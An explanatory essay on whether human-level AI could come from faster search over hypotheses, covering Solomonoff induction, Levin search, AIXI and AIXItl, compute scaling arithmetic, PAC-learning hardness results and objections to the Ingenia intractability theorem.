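# General intelligence through faster search over hypotheses, and the computing power it would need

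## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in full. Its main tool today is the neural network, a large formula whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights.

On one view, all learning is a search through possible rules for one that predicts the data well. A machine that could find such rules quickly, for any sort of data, would then be generally intelligent. It could do the range of intellectual work that people do, which is roughly what forecasters mean by human-level AI, though their exact definitions differ.

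The main objection is that a search through all possible rules would need more computation than anyone could supply, because long rules vastly outnumber short ones. People who see learning as a search can therefore disagree sharply about when, or whether, human-level AI will arrive, depending on how much of the search they think a machine can skip.

### Several rules for the same numbers

Suppose a learner sees three (x, y) pairs, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4), and must predict y when x is 4.

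At least three rules fit the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4) equally well, but they predict different values of y for x = 4. Doubling y each time, or y = 2ˣ⁻¹, gives 8. Adding 1, then 2, then 3, or y = (x² − x + 2)/2, gives 7. Repeating 1, 2, 4 forever gives 1. Each of these rules is a hypothesis, which is a rule, program or set of network weights that could explain or predict the data. The hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses the learner can represent.

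More data rules out some hypotheses but still leaves others. If the fourth value is 7, that rules out the doubling rule and the cycle. But a rule that starts from 1, 2, 4 and then keeps adding up the last three values also gives 7, and its next value is 13, while the adding rule's is 11. More generally, adding the term c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to any rule that fits the first four pairs gives a rule that also fits them, because the term is zero at each of those x values. At x = 5 it changes the prediction by 24c, where c can be any number.

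The computer scientist Aaronson raises the same difficulty in *PHYS771 Lecture 15*. Someone who has seen 500 black ravens has no basis for expecting the next one to be black without a further assumption, such as that all the ravens come from the same distribution. A learner must start with a preference among hypotheses, because the data cannot supply one.

Simpler hypotheses are usually preferred. One way to measure simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis down in a given code. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal that weights hypotheses by their simplicity and updates the weights as data comes in. An explainer titled *solomonoff induction* says this would require infinite computing power.

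### Error and optima

A search has to score hypotheses, and a learner scores them by error, which measures how far a hypothesis's predictions are from the data. A common way to calculate error is to square the difference between each prediction and the corresponding data point, then add the squares. If we use a much narrower space than before, in which every rule starts at 1 and multiplies by a whole number k at each step, each rule predicts 1, k, k². The data are 1, 2, 4, so the error is (k − 2)² + (k² − 4)².

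| Multiplier k | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 50 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 26 |

The multiplier 2 is the global optimum, the best hypothesis in the whole space. The multiplier −2 is a local optimum because no small change improves it, though a better hypothesis exists. It predicts 1, −2, 4, where only the middle number is wrong.

Suppose a learner moves one step at a time to whichever neighbour has the lower error. Starting from 0, it moves to 1 and then to 2, where it finds the right rule. Starting from −1, the same learner moves to −2 and stays there, because both neighbours have higher error.

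Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, works on the same principle with finer steps. It repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that most reduces the error. If k need not be a whole number, gradient descent from −1 stops at about −1.71, where the error is about 14.9. A real network has millions or billions of weights instead of the single k, and a landscape with that many directions may have traps like this one or hardly any.

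A search can escape a trap with little computation. One way is to start again from a random place and keep the best result. Four of the seven starting points in the table lead to the global optimum, so five random starts would all miss it only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Another way is exhaustive search, which tests every hypothesis in the space in some order until one succeeds, and is the obvious choice when there are only seven.

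### Counting the cost

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Calculating the error of one multiplier takes six FLOP (one multiplication to get k², two subtractions, two squarings and an addition), so the whole table took 42 FLOP.

In a richer space, where writing down a hypothesis takes n yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ hypotheses, and each further choice doubles the number. A procedure takes exponential time if its running time multiplies by a constant factor each time the problem grows by one unit, and polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². A procedure that takes n² steps needs 100 steps at n = 10 and 10,000 at n = 100, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 1,024 and about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

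This distinction determines how much hardware improvements help. Doubling a computer's speed lets an n² procedure handle a problem about 41 per cent larger in the same time, but lets a 2ⁿ procedure handle only one more yes-or-no choice. Running the search in parallel doesn't help much either. If the 100-choice space were divided among 100 billion processors, roughly one for every neuron in a human brain, and each tested a billion hypotheses a second, the search would take about 400 years. Adding ten more choices would increase that to about 400,000 years.

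### The argument in five premises

The case for general intelligence through faster search rests on five premises.

1. Learning is finding a good hypothesis in a space. This covers recognising a face, picking up a language and forming a scientific theory. The spaces differ, and so do the measures of error, but the task has the same form each time.
2. Exhaustive search of a rich enough space takes exponential time. "Rich enough" means that the space contains hypotheses good enough for the tasks in question. A space of seven multipliers is quick to search and useless for learning French.
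3. A good local optimum suffices. The learner never needs the best hypothesis in the space, or a proof that it has found it. It needs one whose predictions serve the purpose.
4. A statistical model of the space finds a good local optimum quickly. Such a model is a learned probability distribution that says which hypotheses are worth trying first.
5. The hardware is or will be affordable. The computation that remains, after the model has cut the search down, is within reach of somebody's budget.

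Most of the novelty is in the fourth premise, and the multipliers show how it is meant to work. A learner that has already solved many number puzzles may have noticed that negative multipliers are rarely the answer. It will try positive ones first, and a search from any positive start avoids the trap at −2. In a large space, this can save an enormous number of tries. If the model gives good hypotheses a combined probability of one in a million, a learner that draws candidates from the model will need about a million tries on average, whether the space holds a billion hypotheses or 2¹⁰⁰. This assumes that the learner can recognise a good hypothesis when it draws one, which takes a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed solution is correct or scores how good it is. In the number puzzle, the verifier is the error formula.

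The third and fourth premises have to hold for the same standard of "good". Even if hypotheses that meet a low standard can be found quickly, and some local optimum is good enough for general intelligence, the argument would fail if none of the optima that are quick to find are good enough for general intelligence.

"Affordable", in the fifth premise, also has to cover more than a single run. Suppose somebody had a design that ran at human speed on a supercomputer costing a billion dollars a year. Educating it to adulthood could take decades, and the first design would almost certainly be wrong. The builder therefore has to be able to afford many failed attempts. Better algorithms reduce the cost, as do better chips, so forecasters often speak of effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

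The argument goes back to the heuristic search hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, proposed in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. The hypothesis is that an intelligent system solves problems by generating candidate solutions in the form of symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one works. They thought that the job of intelligence was to avert the exponential explosion by using whatever information the problem gives about where to look next. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses such information to guide the search.

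Newell and Simon mainly studied problem solving, such as finding a move in chess or a step in a proof, and programmers usually wrote the heuristics by hand. The five premises apply heuristic search to learning. The candidates are now rules about the data, and the machine has to learn its own heuristics for where to search.

### Where people disagree

The disagreement over these premises was clear in a mid-2010s argument on an internet forum, under a post claiming that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction.

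The post reached neural networks by replacing computer programs with logic circuits, and then with circuits whose gates take graded values. Programs are hard to search by small steps because flipping a few bits seldom yields a similar program. Logic circuits are somewhat easier to search, but each gate is still either on or off. With graded values, a slight change to one connection changes the output slightly, so one can work backwards through the circuit, find how much each connection contributes to the output, and adjust them all to improve it. This method is called gradient descent, and the graded circuit is a neural network. The post acknowledged a gap in this derivation, which is that gradient descent ends with a single hypothesis, whereas the ideal method keeps many. The difference matters when several hypotheses fit the data but predict different things, as with the 8, the 7 and the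 1 above.

People still make versions of this claim. Lucius, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, suggests with a good deal of hedging that fitting a big function to data by local optimisation is a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Solomonoff induction, provided the function can behave at least passably like a general-purpose computer with limited resources. *Proof idea* sketches how one might prove a related result for transformers and recurrent networks, that a learner which initially treats all settings of the weights as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule predicts about as well as any other procedure within the same limits on computation. The sketch is at an early stage, and it concerns a learner that considers all settings of the weights together, so it would not by itself show that gradient descent finds a good one.

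In the forum argument, one commenter thought that finding the optimal network might well produce general intelligence. That would amount to circuit minimisation, the problem of finding the smallest circuit that does a given job, and anyone who could solve it would have the best practical hypothesis for any problem. But the commenter thought this was probably impossible because the task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. In the commenter's view, the networks of the time fell short of general intelligence because training did not come close to finding the optimal one. Anyone who holds this view rejects the third premise, because they think the local optima within reach are too poor and the good ones take too much computation to find.

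Another participant thought that a solution need only be good enough to justify the computation spent finding it. Returns diminish as solutions improve, so for a complicated problem the exact global optimum is rarely worth the computation. This participant even called modern gradient descent a powerful global optimiser, on the grounds that practitioners give networks more weights than they strictly need and add randomness to the training, and that both help a search get past bad regions. Objectors replied that a method with no guarantee of reaching the global optimum should not be called a global optimiser. The disagreement is partly about what that term means. As someone in the thread pointed out, whether a search ends at the global optimum depends on the landscape as well as the method, and on a landscape with a single valley even the simplest downhill search gets there.

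A third view was that a better optimiser is not what AI lacks. Its holder argued that superior optimisation is unlikely to explain human intelligence, because gradient descent already learned many tasks faster and better than people do, and most scientists doubted that the brain runs anything as sophisticated. They gave the example of image recognition, where one large undifferentiated network that takes in every pixel will do far worse, even with the best possible weights, than a convolutional network, which reuses the same small pattern detector all over the image. The convolutional design builds in the fact that an edge looks the same wherever it appears.

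The commenter who had brought up circuit minimisation was not persuaded by the example, and the two were probably talking about different optima. The best weights for a fixed, undifferentiated network are the ones with the lowest error on the pictures it has seen. The smallest circuit that fits those pictures would very likely reuse its parts, since reuse makes a circuit smaller. The image example is compatible with the fourth premise if one counts the convolutional design as knowledge about which hypotheses to try first. It is a problem for anyone who expects search speed alone to be enough, because in this case a person supplied that knowledge.

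Participants in the thread also discussed how a learner with an excellent hypothesis decides what to do, which the five premises leave out. One side called this step trivial. The other answered that, however good the model, it is impossible to choose an action by simulating every possible series of actions thousands of steps ahead. Choosing among plans is also a search, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

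## What it costs to try every hypothesis

The second premise is that exhaustive search of a rich enough space takes exponential time. The richest space that theorists commonly use is the set of all computer programs, since it contains every rule a computer could follow. They have worked out in some detail how much computation it would take to search this space, and a few of their methods seem to need only a fast enough computer to produce general intelligence.

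### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed Solomonoff induction in 1964 as a way of predicting any sequence of bits. It weights each program for a general-purpose computer by the chance that coin flips would spell it out. A program of L bits has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program has half that. To predict the next bit, the method keeps every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far, then separately adds up the weights of those that continue with a 1 and those that continue with a 0. If the first total is three times the second, the probability of a 1 is 75 per cent.

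This method needs very little data. If a program of k bits generates the sequence, that program alone gives the whole sequence a weight of at least 2⁻ᵏ. The probabilities that the method assigns to the successive correct bits multiply to at least that weight, so the method cannot go on being wrong. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives a limit on the total error, which is the sum of the probabilities assigned to wrong bits. The limit is k ln 2 plus a much smaller term. For a program of 1,000 bits, it is about 700, even if the sequence never ends.

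No computer can carry out the method, however. Some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no general test can tell them from programs that are merely slow, so the totals never become final. A cleverer method of calculation would not help. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg proves this in *solomonoff induction* with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build an endless sequence by repeatedly computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choosing a bit to which it gives no more than a 50 per cent chance. The sequence follows a computable rule, since producing it only requires running the predictor, yet the predictor never learns it.

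Solomonoff induction can be approximated, but Sterkenburg points out that no approximation succeeds on all computable patterns, which is what made the ideal attractive. Also, any predictor that a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of general-purpose computer and some set of limits. We therefore learn little from the claim that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction until somebody specifies which patterns the networks learn well.

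### A time limit on every program

The calculation becomes possible if we ignore programs longer than L bits and stop each of the others after t steps. There are 2ᴸ programs of exactly L bits and nearly as many shorter ones, so the calculation takes at most about 2ᴸ⁺¹ × t steps. This maximum grows exponentially with L. Allowing programs to be one bit longer doubles it, as does doubling the time limit.

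A shortcut might give equally good predictions without running all the programs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes one that would work in polynomial time if a fast procedure can tell strings that some short, quick program produces from strings that no short program produces. The obstacle is computational depth, which is roughly how much longer a description of the data becomes when the program has to be quick. An earlier sampling method takes time exponential in this depth, which can be about as large as the program that generated the data. The new method takes most of the past data as given and computes predictions for only a short recent stretch. The depth of such a stretch averages about the logarithm of t, so time exponential in the depth is only polynomial in t.

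The assumption is very strong because it would mean that one-way functions don't exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) says that these time-limited probabilities can be computed efficiently roughly if and only if there are no one-way functions.

### Levin search

Leonid Levin published a different approach in 1973. It suits problems where a verifier can check a proposed solution quickly, such as finding the factors of a large number, where the check is a multiplication. Levin search needs no time limit chosen in advance, because it raises the limit as it goes:

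1. Set a total budget of T = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of length l for T × 2⁻ˡ steps, including the time needed to check its output. Skip programs too long to get even one step.
3. Stop if the verifier accepts an output.
4. Otherwise double T and return to step 2.

The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another. The shares 2⁻ˡ then add up to at most 1, so a round never takes more than T steps.

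These shares give a bound on the total time. Suppose a program of L bits solves the problem and takes τ steps to run and check. If all the programs ran side by side, this one would get a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the computer's time, so it would finish by the time the computer had done 2ᴸ × τ steps in total. Working in rounds takes slightly longer. The solver finishes in the first round where T is at least 2ᴸ × τ, so T is then less than twice that amount. The earlier rounds together take less than T, so the total is less than 4 × 2ᴸ × τ. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber notes that the last round takes roughly half the total time.

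If the solver is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, the side-by-side version takes about a billion steps, or one second on a computer that does a billion steps a second. A 40-bit solver that also needs 1,000 steps would take 13 days to find, and a 60-bit solver about 37,000 years.

Despite these figures, Levin search is optimal in a technical sense. The factor 2ᴸ depends on the solver but not on the size of the problem, so on large problems Levin search is slower than any given solver by at most a constant factor. Levin recalls noticing that this held for any search problem. It holds even for solvers that nobody has discovered, and for better search methods, because these are programs too. Hutter (2002) makes this last point about a cruder relative of Levin search in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. By the same reasoning, if some program could learn as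 well as a person does, and a verifier could recognise it, Levin search would eventually find it.

In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) asked whether search time could grow polynomially rather than exponentially with program length. One reason to doubt this is that any n-bit solution has a program slightly longer than n bits that just prints it. A search whose running time grew polynomially with program length would therefore solve, in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions are short and quick to check, including the NP-hard ones.

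### AIXI and AIXItl

Solomonoff induction only predicts, but general intelligence also involves acting. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) extends Solomonoff induction to an agent called AIXI. In each cycle the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that could be its environment. AIXI keeps every program that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given its actions, and weights each L-bit program by 2⁻ᴸ. It then finds the course of action with the highest total reward up to some future cycle, averaged over these programs by weight, and takes the first step. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is incomputable.

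AIXI remains impractical even when its programs are limited to L bits and t steps, because it also has to follow every possible series of actions and observations. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations in each cycle, looking ten cycles ahead can multiply the computing time of 2ᴸ × t by 10²⁰. The same problem came up in the forum argument about neural networks. All this computation also brings little benefit. Hutter remarks that in chess the result would beat any player that checks every line of play within a reasonable time t, but that such a player is very poor.

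AIXItl, Hutter's computable version, searches through agents instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action in every cycle, together with an estimate of the reward it will go on to earn. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of P bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some candidate never overestimates its own expected reward. Keep the candidates that have such a proof and are no longer than L bits.
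2. In each cycle, run every remaining candidate for at most t steps. If a candidate runs out of time, set its estimate to zero.
3. Take the action proposed by the candidate with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a worthless program could win every time by promising an enormous reward.

Each decision takes about 2ᴸ × t steps, and the proofs take about P² × 2ᴾ steps at the start. If L is 100 bits, which is about 12 characters of text, and t is a billion steps, a single decision takes about 10³⁹ steps. A computer that did 10²⁰ steps a second would need 400 billion years. The proofs take even more steps, since a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

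People often shorten Hutter's theorem about this procedure to the claim that AIXItl is at least as good as any agent limited to L bits and t steps. This leaves out that AIXItl gets about 2ᴸ × t steps for each decision, compared with t for the other agent. On the same computer, the other agent could be far better. The theorem also assumes that the environment stays unchanged while AIXItl computes each decision, which would be true of few environments if a decision took 400 billion years.

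The theorem also leaves out many good agents. A chess program trained by trial and error may play very well even if nobody can prove a useful limit on its expected reward, and AIXItl would then discard it or give it a low estimate. Hutter accepts that some efficient programs may have no such proof, or only a very long one. The theorem ranks the agents that do qualify by the reward they can justify expecting, averaged over all possible environments, so it doesn't guarantee the highest reward in our own. It also treats candidates as interchangeable from one cycle to the next. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, which is usually very difficult.

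Still, if some short, quick program acts intelligently and has a proof of the required kind, we can already write down an explicit procedure that does at least as well by the theorem's measure. Hutter describes this as reducing the problem of AI to computational questions.

### Paying the cost once

Levin search pays the factor 2ᴸ on every problem, and AIXItl pays it on every decision. The algorithm that gave Hutter's 2002 paper its title replaces this factor with a cost that does not grow with the problem. It starts from a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program known to be correct, and runs three processes at once:

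- One process, with 10 per cent of the computer's time, goes through all proofs in order. It looks for proofs that some other program gives the same answers within a stated time bound.
- Another, also with 10 per cent, calculates what those time bounds come to for the input at hand.
- The last, with 80 per cent, runs the program that has the lowest known bound for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up.

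If a program has a provable time bound of t steps, Hutter's algorithm takes at most 5t steps, plus a multiple of the time needed to calculate the bound, plus a constant. The factor is 5 because restarting with doubled limits can take up to four times the bound, and the process that does this gets only four-fifths of the computer's time (4 ÷ 0.8 = 5).

Matrix multiplication shows the appeal of Hutter's algorithm. The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about 2n³ steps, and known faster methods take about n²·⁸¹. If a much faster method exists that nobody has found, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already runs within a factor of about 5 of that method's time on large enough matrices.

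The condition "large enough" is hard to meet because the constant is about 40 × 2ᵐ⁺¹ steps, multiplied by something of the order of m², where m is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the first part alone is about 10³⁰³. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous", and *The New AI* notes more generally that both multiplicative and additive constants can make a universal search impractical.

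The algorithm is also difficult to use for building AI, because it needs a formal specification and nobody has one for human-level AI. Hutter himself says the algorithm is no help with poorly specified problems.

### One bit for each doubling

All these methods depend on how many programs a computer can try. A computer that can run N tests can try every program about log₂ N bits long, so doubling its speed adds only one bit to that length.

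The table applies this to a computer that runs 10²⁰ tests a second, the combined speed of the processors in the earlier example. The last column assumes that computer speed doubles every two years.

| Program length | Time to test all programs | Doublings needed to finish in a year | Years of hardware growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 3.4 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 100 bits | 400 years | 9 | 18 |
| 120 bits | 420 million years | 29 | 58 |
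| 200 bits | 5 × 10³² years | 109 | 218 |
| 1,000 bits | 3 × 10²⁷³ years | 909 | 1,818 |

Search time grows exponentially with program length, but the years of hardware growth needed to compensate grow only linearly. Going from 100 bits to 200 multiplies the work by about 10³⁰, which adds 200 years of waiting if computing power keeps doubling every two years.

### Would faster hardware be enough?

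These two columns correspond to the two sides of another forum argument, under the post *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*. The post reviewed many predictions and concluded that the weakest argument for AI was "Moore's Law hence AI!" Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. One example came from Hans Moravec, who suggested in 1977 that machines able to think as well as people might begin to appear within ten years if software kept pace with hardware. The post objected that such forecasters rarely explained why a computer with the capacity of a brain would become intelligent.

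One commenter replied that the explanation already existed in theory. Algorithms such as AIXItl need a fixed amount of computation, and hardware that keeps doubling will eventually provide it, so AI would be a matter of time even if nobody improved the software. Others answered that a few more orders of magnitude of computing power would not overcome a combinatorial explosion, and one doubted that the entire visible universe had enough for a reasonable AIXI-like algorithm.

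The first commenter was right that steady doubling of computing power would eventually reach any fixed threshold. Searching all 200-bit programs, for example, will take the same amount of computation next century as it does now. Combinatorial growth is faster than exponential growth, but that doesn't matter here because the number of programs to search is fixed. The commenter also said that the argument depended on growth continuing.

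But growth cannot continue for as long as the argument requires. Suppose each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe were a computer that had been running 10²⁰ tests a second since the Big Bang. Together they would have run about 4 × 10¹¹⁷ tests, enough to try every program of 390 bits, or about 49 characters. Starting from one computer, it would take 266 doublings, or about 530 years at the rate in the table, to use up all the atoms. The 390-bit limit is generous, because it counts each test as a single operation. If a test took 10¹⁵ operations, the limit would fall by about 50 bits, and checking whether a program learns as well as a person does would take much longer than checking a multiplication.

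The dispute therefore depends on how long the program has to be. It would not have to contain everything an adult knows, since a good learner can get most of that from data. But Hutter raises the possibility that evolution has stored so much useful information in our genes that starting from a short program would be too slow. Nobody knows how short a good learner could be. If it fits into 150 bits, the first commenter could still be right, but that seems very unlikely, since a single page of ordinary program code probably takes several thousand bits even after compression. No computer that could ever exist could search exhaustively through programs of that length, so anyone forecasting from hardware growth has to assume a method of learning that avoids exhaustive search.

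By the same arithmetic, anything that makes the right program one bit shorter, such as a better programming language or a learned model of which programs to try first, halves the search, which helps as much as doubling the speed of every computer. Making the program 100 bits shorter would speed up the search as much as 200 years of Moore's law.

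## Whether learning is intractable in the worst case

Exhaustive search through programs would take too much computation, so a human-level learner would have to find good hypotheses in some other way. Researchers in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computation learning takes, have asked whether any method can always do this in polynomial time. Almost certainly none can, because if some widely believed conjectures are true, there are quite simple kinds of rule that no polynomial-time method can always learn. People disagree about what follows for AI, because a result about the hardest cases may have little bearing on the things people actually learn.

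### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard definition of successful learning in 1984. A learner receives examples, each consisting of an input x and its correct label f(x). The inputs are drawn independently from some distribution D. The learner doesn't know D, and knows only that f belongs to a given class of rules. It must output a hypothesis whose error, the chance of mislabelling a fresh input from D, is at most ε. Because the examples may be unrepresentative, the learner is allowed to fail with probability at most δ. Its hypothesis is therefore "probably approximately correct", which gives PAC learning its name. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the learner must label at least 90 per cent of new inputs correctly in at least 90 per cent of its attempts.

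*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) uses a version of the definition in which a class of rules is learnable in polynomial time if one learner succeeds for every rule in the class and every distribution, in time polynomial in the size of the input, 1/ε and 1/δ. This is a worst-case standard, so a learner that fails on even one strange distribution doesn't meet it.

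The number of examples needed is rarely the obstacle. Suppose the class contains 2ⁿ rules, and the learner outputs any rule that fits all m examples. A rule with error above ε fits a single example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e⁻ᵋᵐ. The chance that at least one such rule fits all m examples is therefore at most 2ⁿ × e⁻ᵋᵐ, which falls to δ once m reaches (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules and the 10 per cent limits above, about 7,000 examples are enough.

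But finding a rule that fits those 7,000 examples could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tests if each rule is tried in turn. The same gap between the examples needed and the computation needed appears in the general theory. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is, determines how many examples PAC learning needs. But *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that this result ignores running time, and that the naive way to achieve it is to go through all the hypotheses.

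### Two classic hardness results

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that finding a hypothesis that fits the training examples can be hard even when the hypothesis is a tiny neural network. Their network has n inputs, two hidden units and an output unit. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any choice of weights and thresholds labels every training example correctly is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

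Their proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a set of training examples. In set splitting we have some items and a list of groups of items, and we want to paint each item red or blue so that no group is all one colour. The network gets one input per item, and the examples are as follows:

- The input with 0 everywhere has the label 1.
- For each item, the input with a 1 in that item's place and 0 elsewhere has the label 0.
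- For each group, the input with a 1 in the place of every member has the label 1.

In the central case, the output unit gives 1 only if both hidden units do. Each single-item example must then turn off at least one hidden unit. We paint the item red if its example turns off the first unit, and blue otherwise. No group can be all red. The all-zero example has to leave the first unit on, so that unit's threshold is zero or less, and each red item has a weight below the threshold. The weights of an all-red group would add up to even less, so the group's example would also turn the unit off and get the wrong label. Weights that fit all the examples therefore give a valid painting. A valid painting gives suitable weights by a similar argument.

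A method that found fitting weights in polynomial time whenever they existed would thus give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. Blum and Rivest's intractability result depends on P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The result also depends on the restrictive conditions that the network must fit every example perfectly and that its design is fixed in advance. Blum and Rivest themselves gave an example of a network that is hard to train but becomes easier after a switch to a more powerful representation. A PAC learner is allowed to make such a switch, since it can output any hypothesis that predicts well, including one outside the class that contains the true rule.

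Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989) that learning remains intractable even when the learner may use any form of hypothesis, assuming that certain public-key codes are secure. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt random bits and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and original bit as they like to use as training examples. A perfect hypothesis exists, because the decryption program containing the key is short and runs quickly. A learner that could find any good hypothesis for such programs in polynomial time would break the code without the key.

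This argument assumes that the code is secure, which in Kearns and Valiant's versions means assuming that factoring large numbers, or a closely related problem, is hard. That is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a secure code must be hard to break for nearly all keys, not just the worst ones. The conclusion is also stronger, since it covers logical formulas and shallow circuits of threshold units (simple neural networks) and rules out even predictions slightly better than a coin toss.

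Recent work has found that much simpler rules can also be hard to learn. A κ-junta is a rule whose label depends on only κ of its N yes-or-no inputs, and the learner doesn't know which ones. The obvious method is to try every set of κ inputs. If ten of 1,000 inputs matter, there are 2.6 × 10²³ such sets, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 8 million years. Vardi proves that when κ is about log N, no method can do much better as N grows, because the exponent of the running time can fall by a factor of at most about (log log N)². The proof assumes that a problem called learning with errors is hard. The problem is to distinguish noisy equations that share a secret solution from random numbers, and much of modern cryptography depends on its difficulty.

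### The Ingenia theorem

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published a result that, unlike these, concerns human intelligence in particular. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (*Computational Brain & Behavior*), they wrote that they had formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They called the result the Ingenia theorem.

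The theorem is about a problem they call AI-by-Learning, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, quotes in full. A learner can draw samples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let Bₛ be those that would be human-like in situation s. Given a length limit K, the learner has to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than K, for which

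Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the score of a random guess. The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1/nᵈ for any fixed d, and so can the learner's own probability of success.

This standard is very low, so a proof that meeting it is intractable would be a strong result. If people might do two of ten possible things in a situation, guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. With n = 1,000 and d = 1, an algorithm that succeeds 20.1 per cent of the time would meet the standard.

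The proof works by reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each sample is a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1, and we know that one of two things is true. Either some quick program of length at most k predicts every label, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than a minute margin. The task is to say which. The proof takes the difficulty of this problem from work by Shuichi Hirahara, who showed in 2022 that learning programs is NP-hard. The reduction runs roughly as follows:

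1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the only human-like behaviour out of two.
2. Run the supposed AI-by-Learning method on the samples, with K set to k.
3. Test the algorithm it returns on fresh samples.

If the algorithm does noticeably better than 50 per cent, a good short program must exist, so the first case holds. If repeated runs never produce such an algorithm, the second case almost certainly holds. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and so for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that AI systems built in the near future could be at best "decoys" that do not capture human cognition.

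### Objections to the theorem

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that D stands for two things. In the informal argument, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The reduction depends on the second meaning, because the samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem are unrelated to human behaviour. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail completely on those samples, in which case step 2 would not work.

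If D can be any distribution, the reduction works, but then AI-by-Learning is just the problem of learning an arbitrary function from examples. Theorists have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are not learnable. But human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A model of people's chess moves, for instance, can use the rules of chess, and a model of how people respond to what they see can use the regular structure of natural images.

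Guerzhoy also argues that the proof's mathematics would stay the same if "human-like AI" were replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it since 2012.

This reductio is not quite valid, because intractability results describe how running time grows as n increases, so success on photographs of one size does not strictly contradict them. But if no single working system can count against the theorem, then the theorem cannot show that any single system is impossible, and human-level AI requires only one. The low standard also makes the conclusion hard to believe, since language models already predict what people will write next far better than chance.

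Guerzhoy sees three barriers to any repaired version of the proof.

First, someone would have to define the distribution of human-like behaviour mathematically. Without that definition, nobody can prove that a hard problem reduces to learning the distribution. Calling it "almost" arbitrary would not help, because it has so much structure.

The argument that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable faces a second barrier. Such an argument might pick out situations in which people carry out a complicated algorithm and show only the result. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since working memory is small. They often use pen and paper, and the written steps could make learning much easier if the training data includes them. The data might also include computer code for the algorithms. If it leaves out the steps, or a secret key, the task may become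 impossible but also uninteresting. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with an unseen random key as long as the message, but this is hardly a failure of intelligence. A repaired proof would therefore have to show that the unlearnable part matters.

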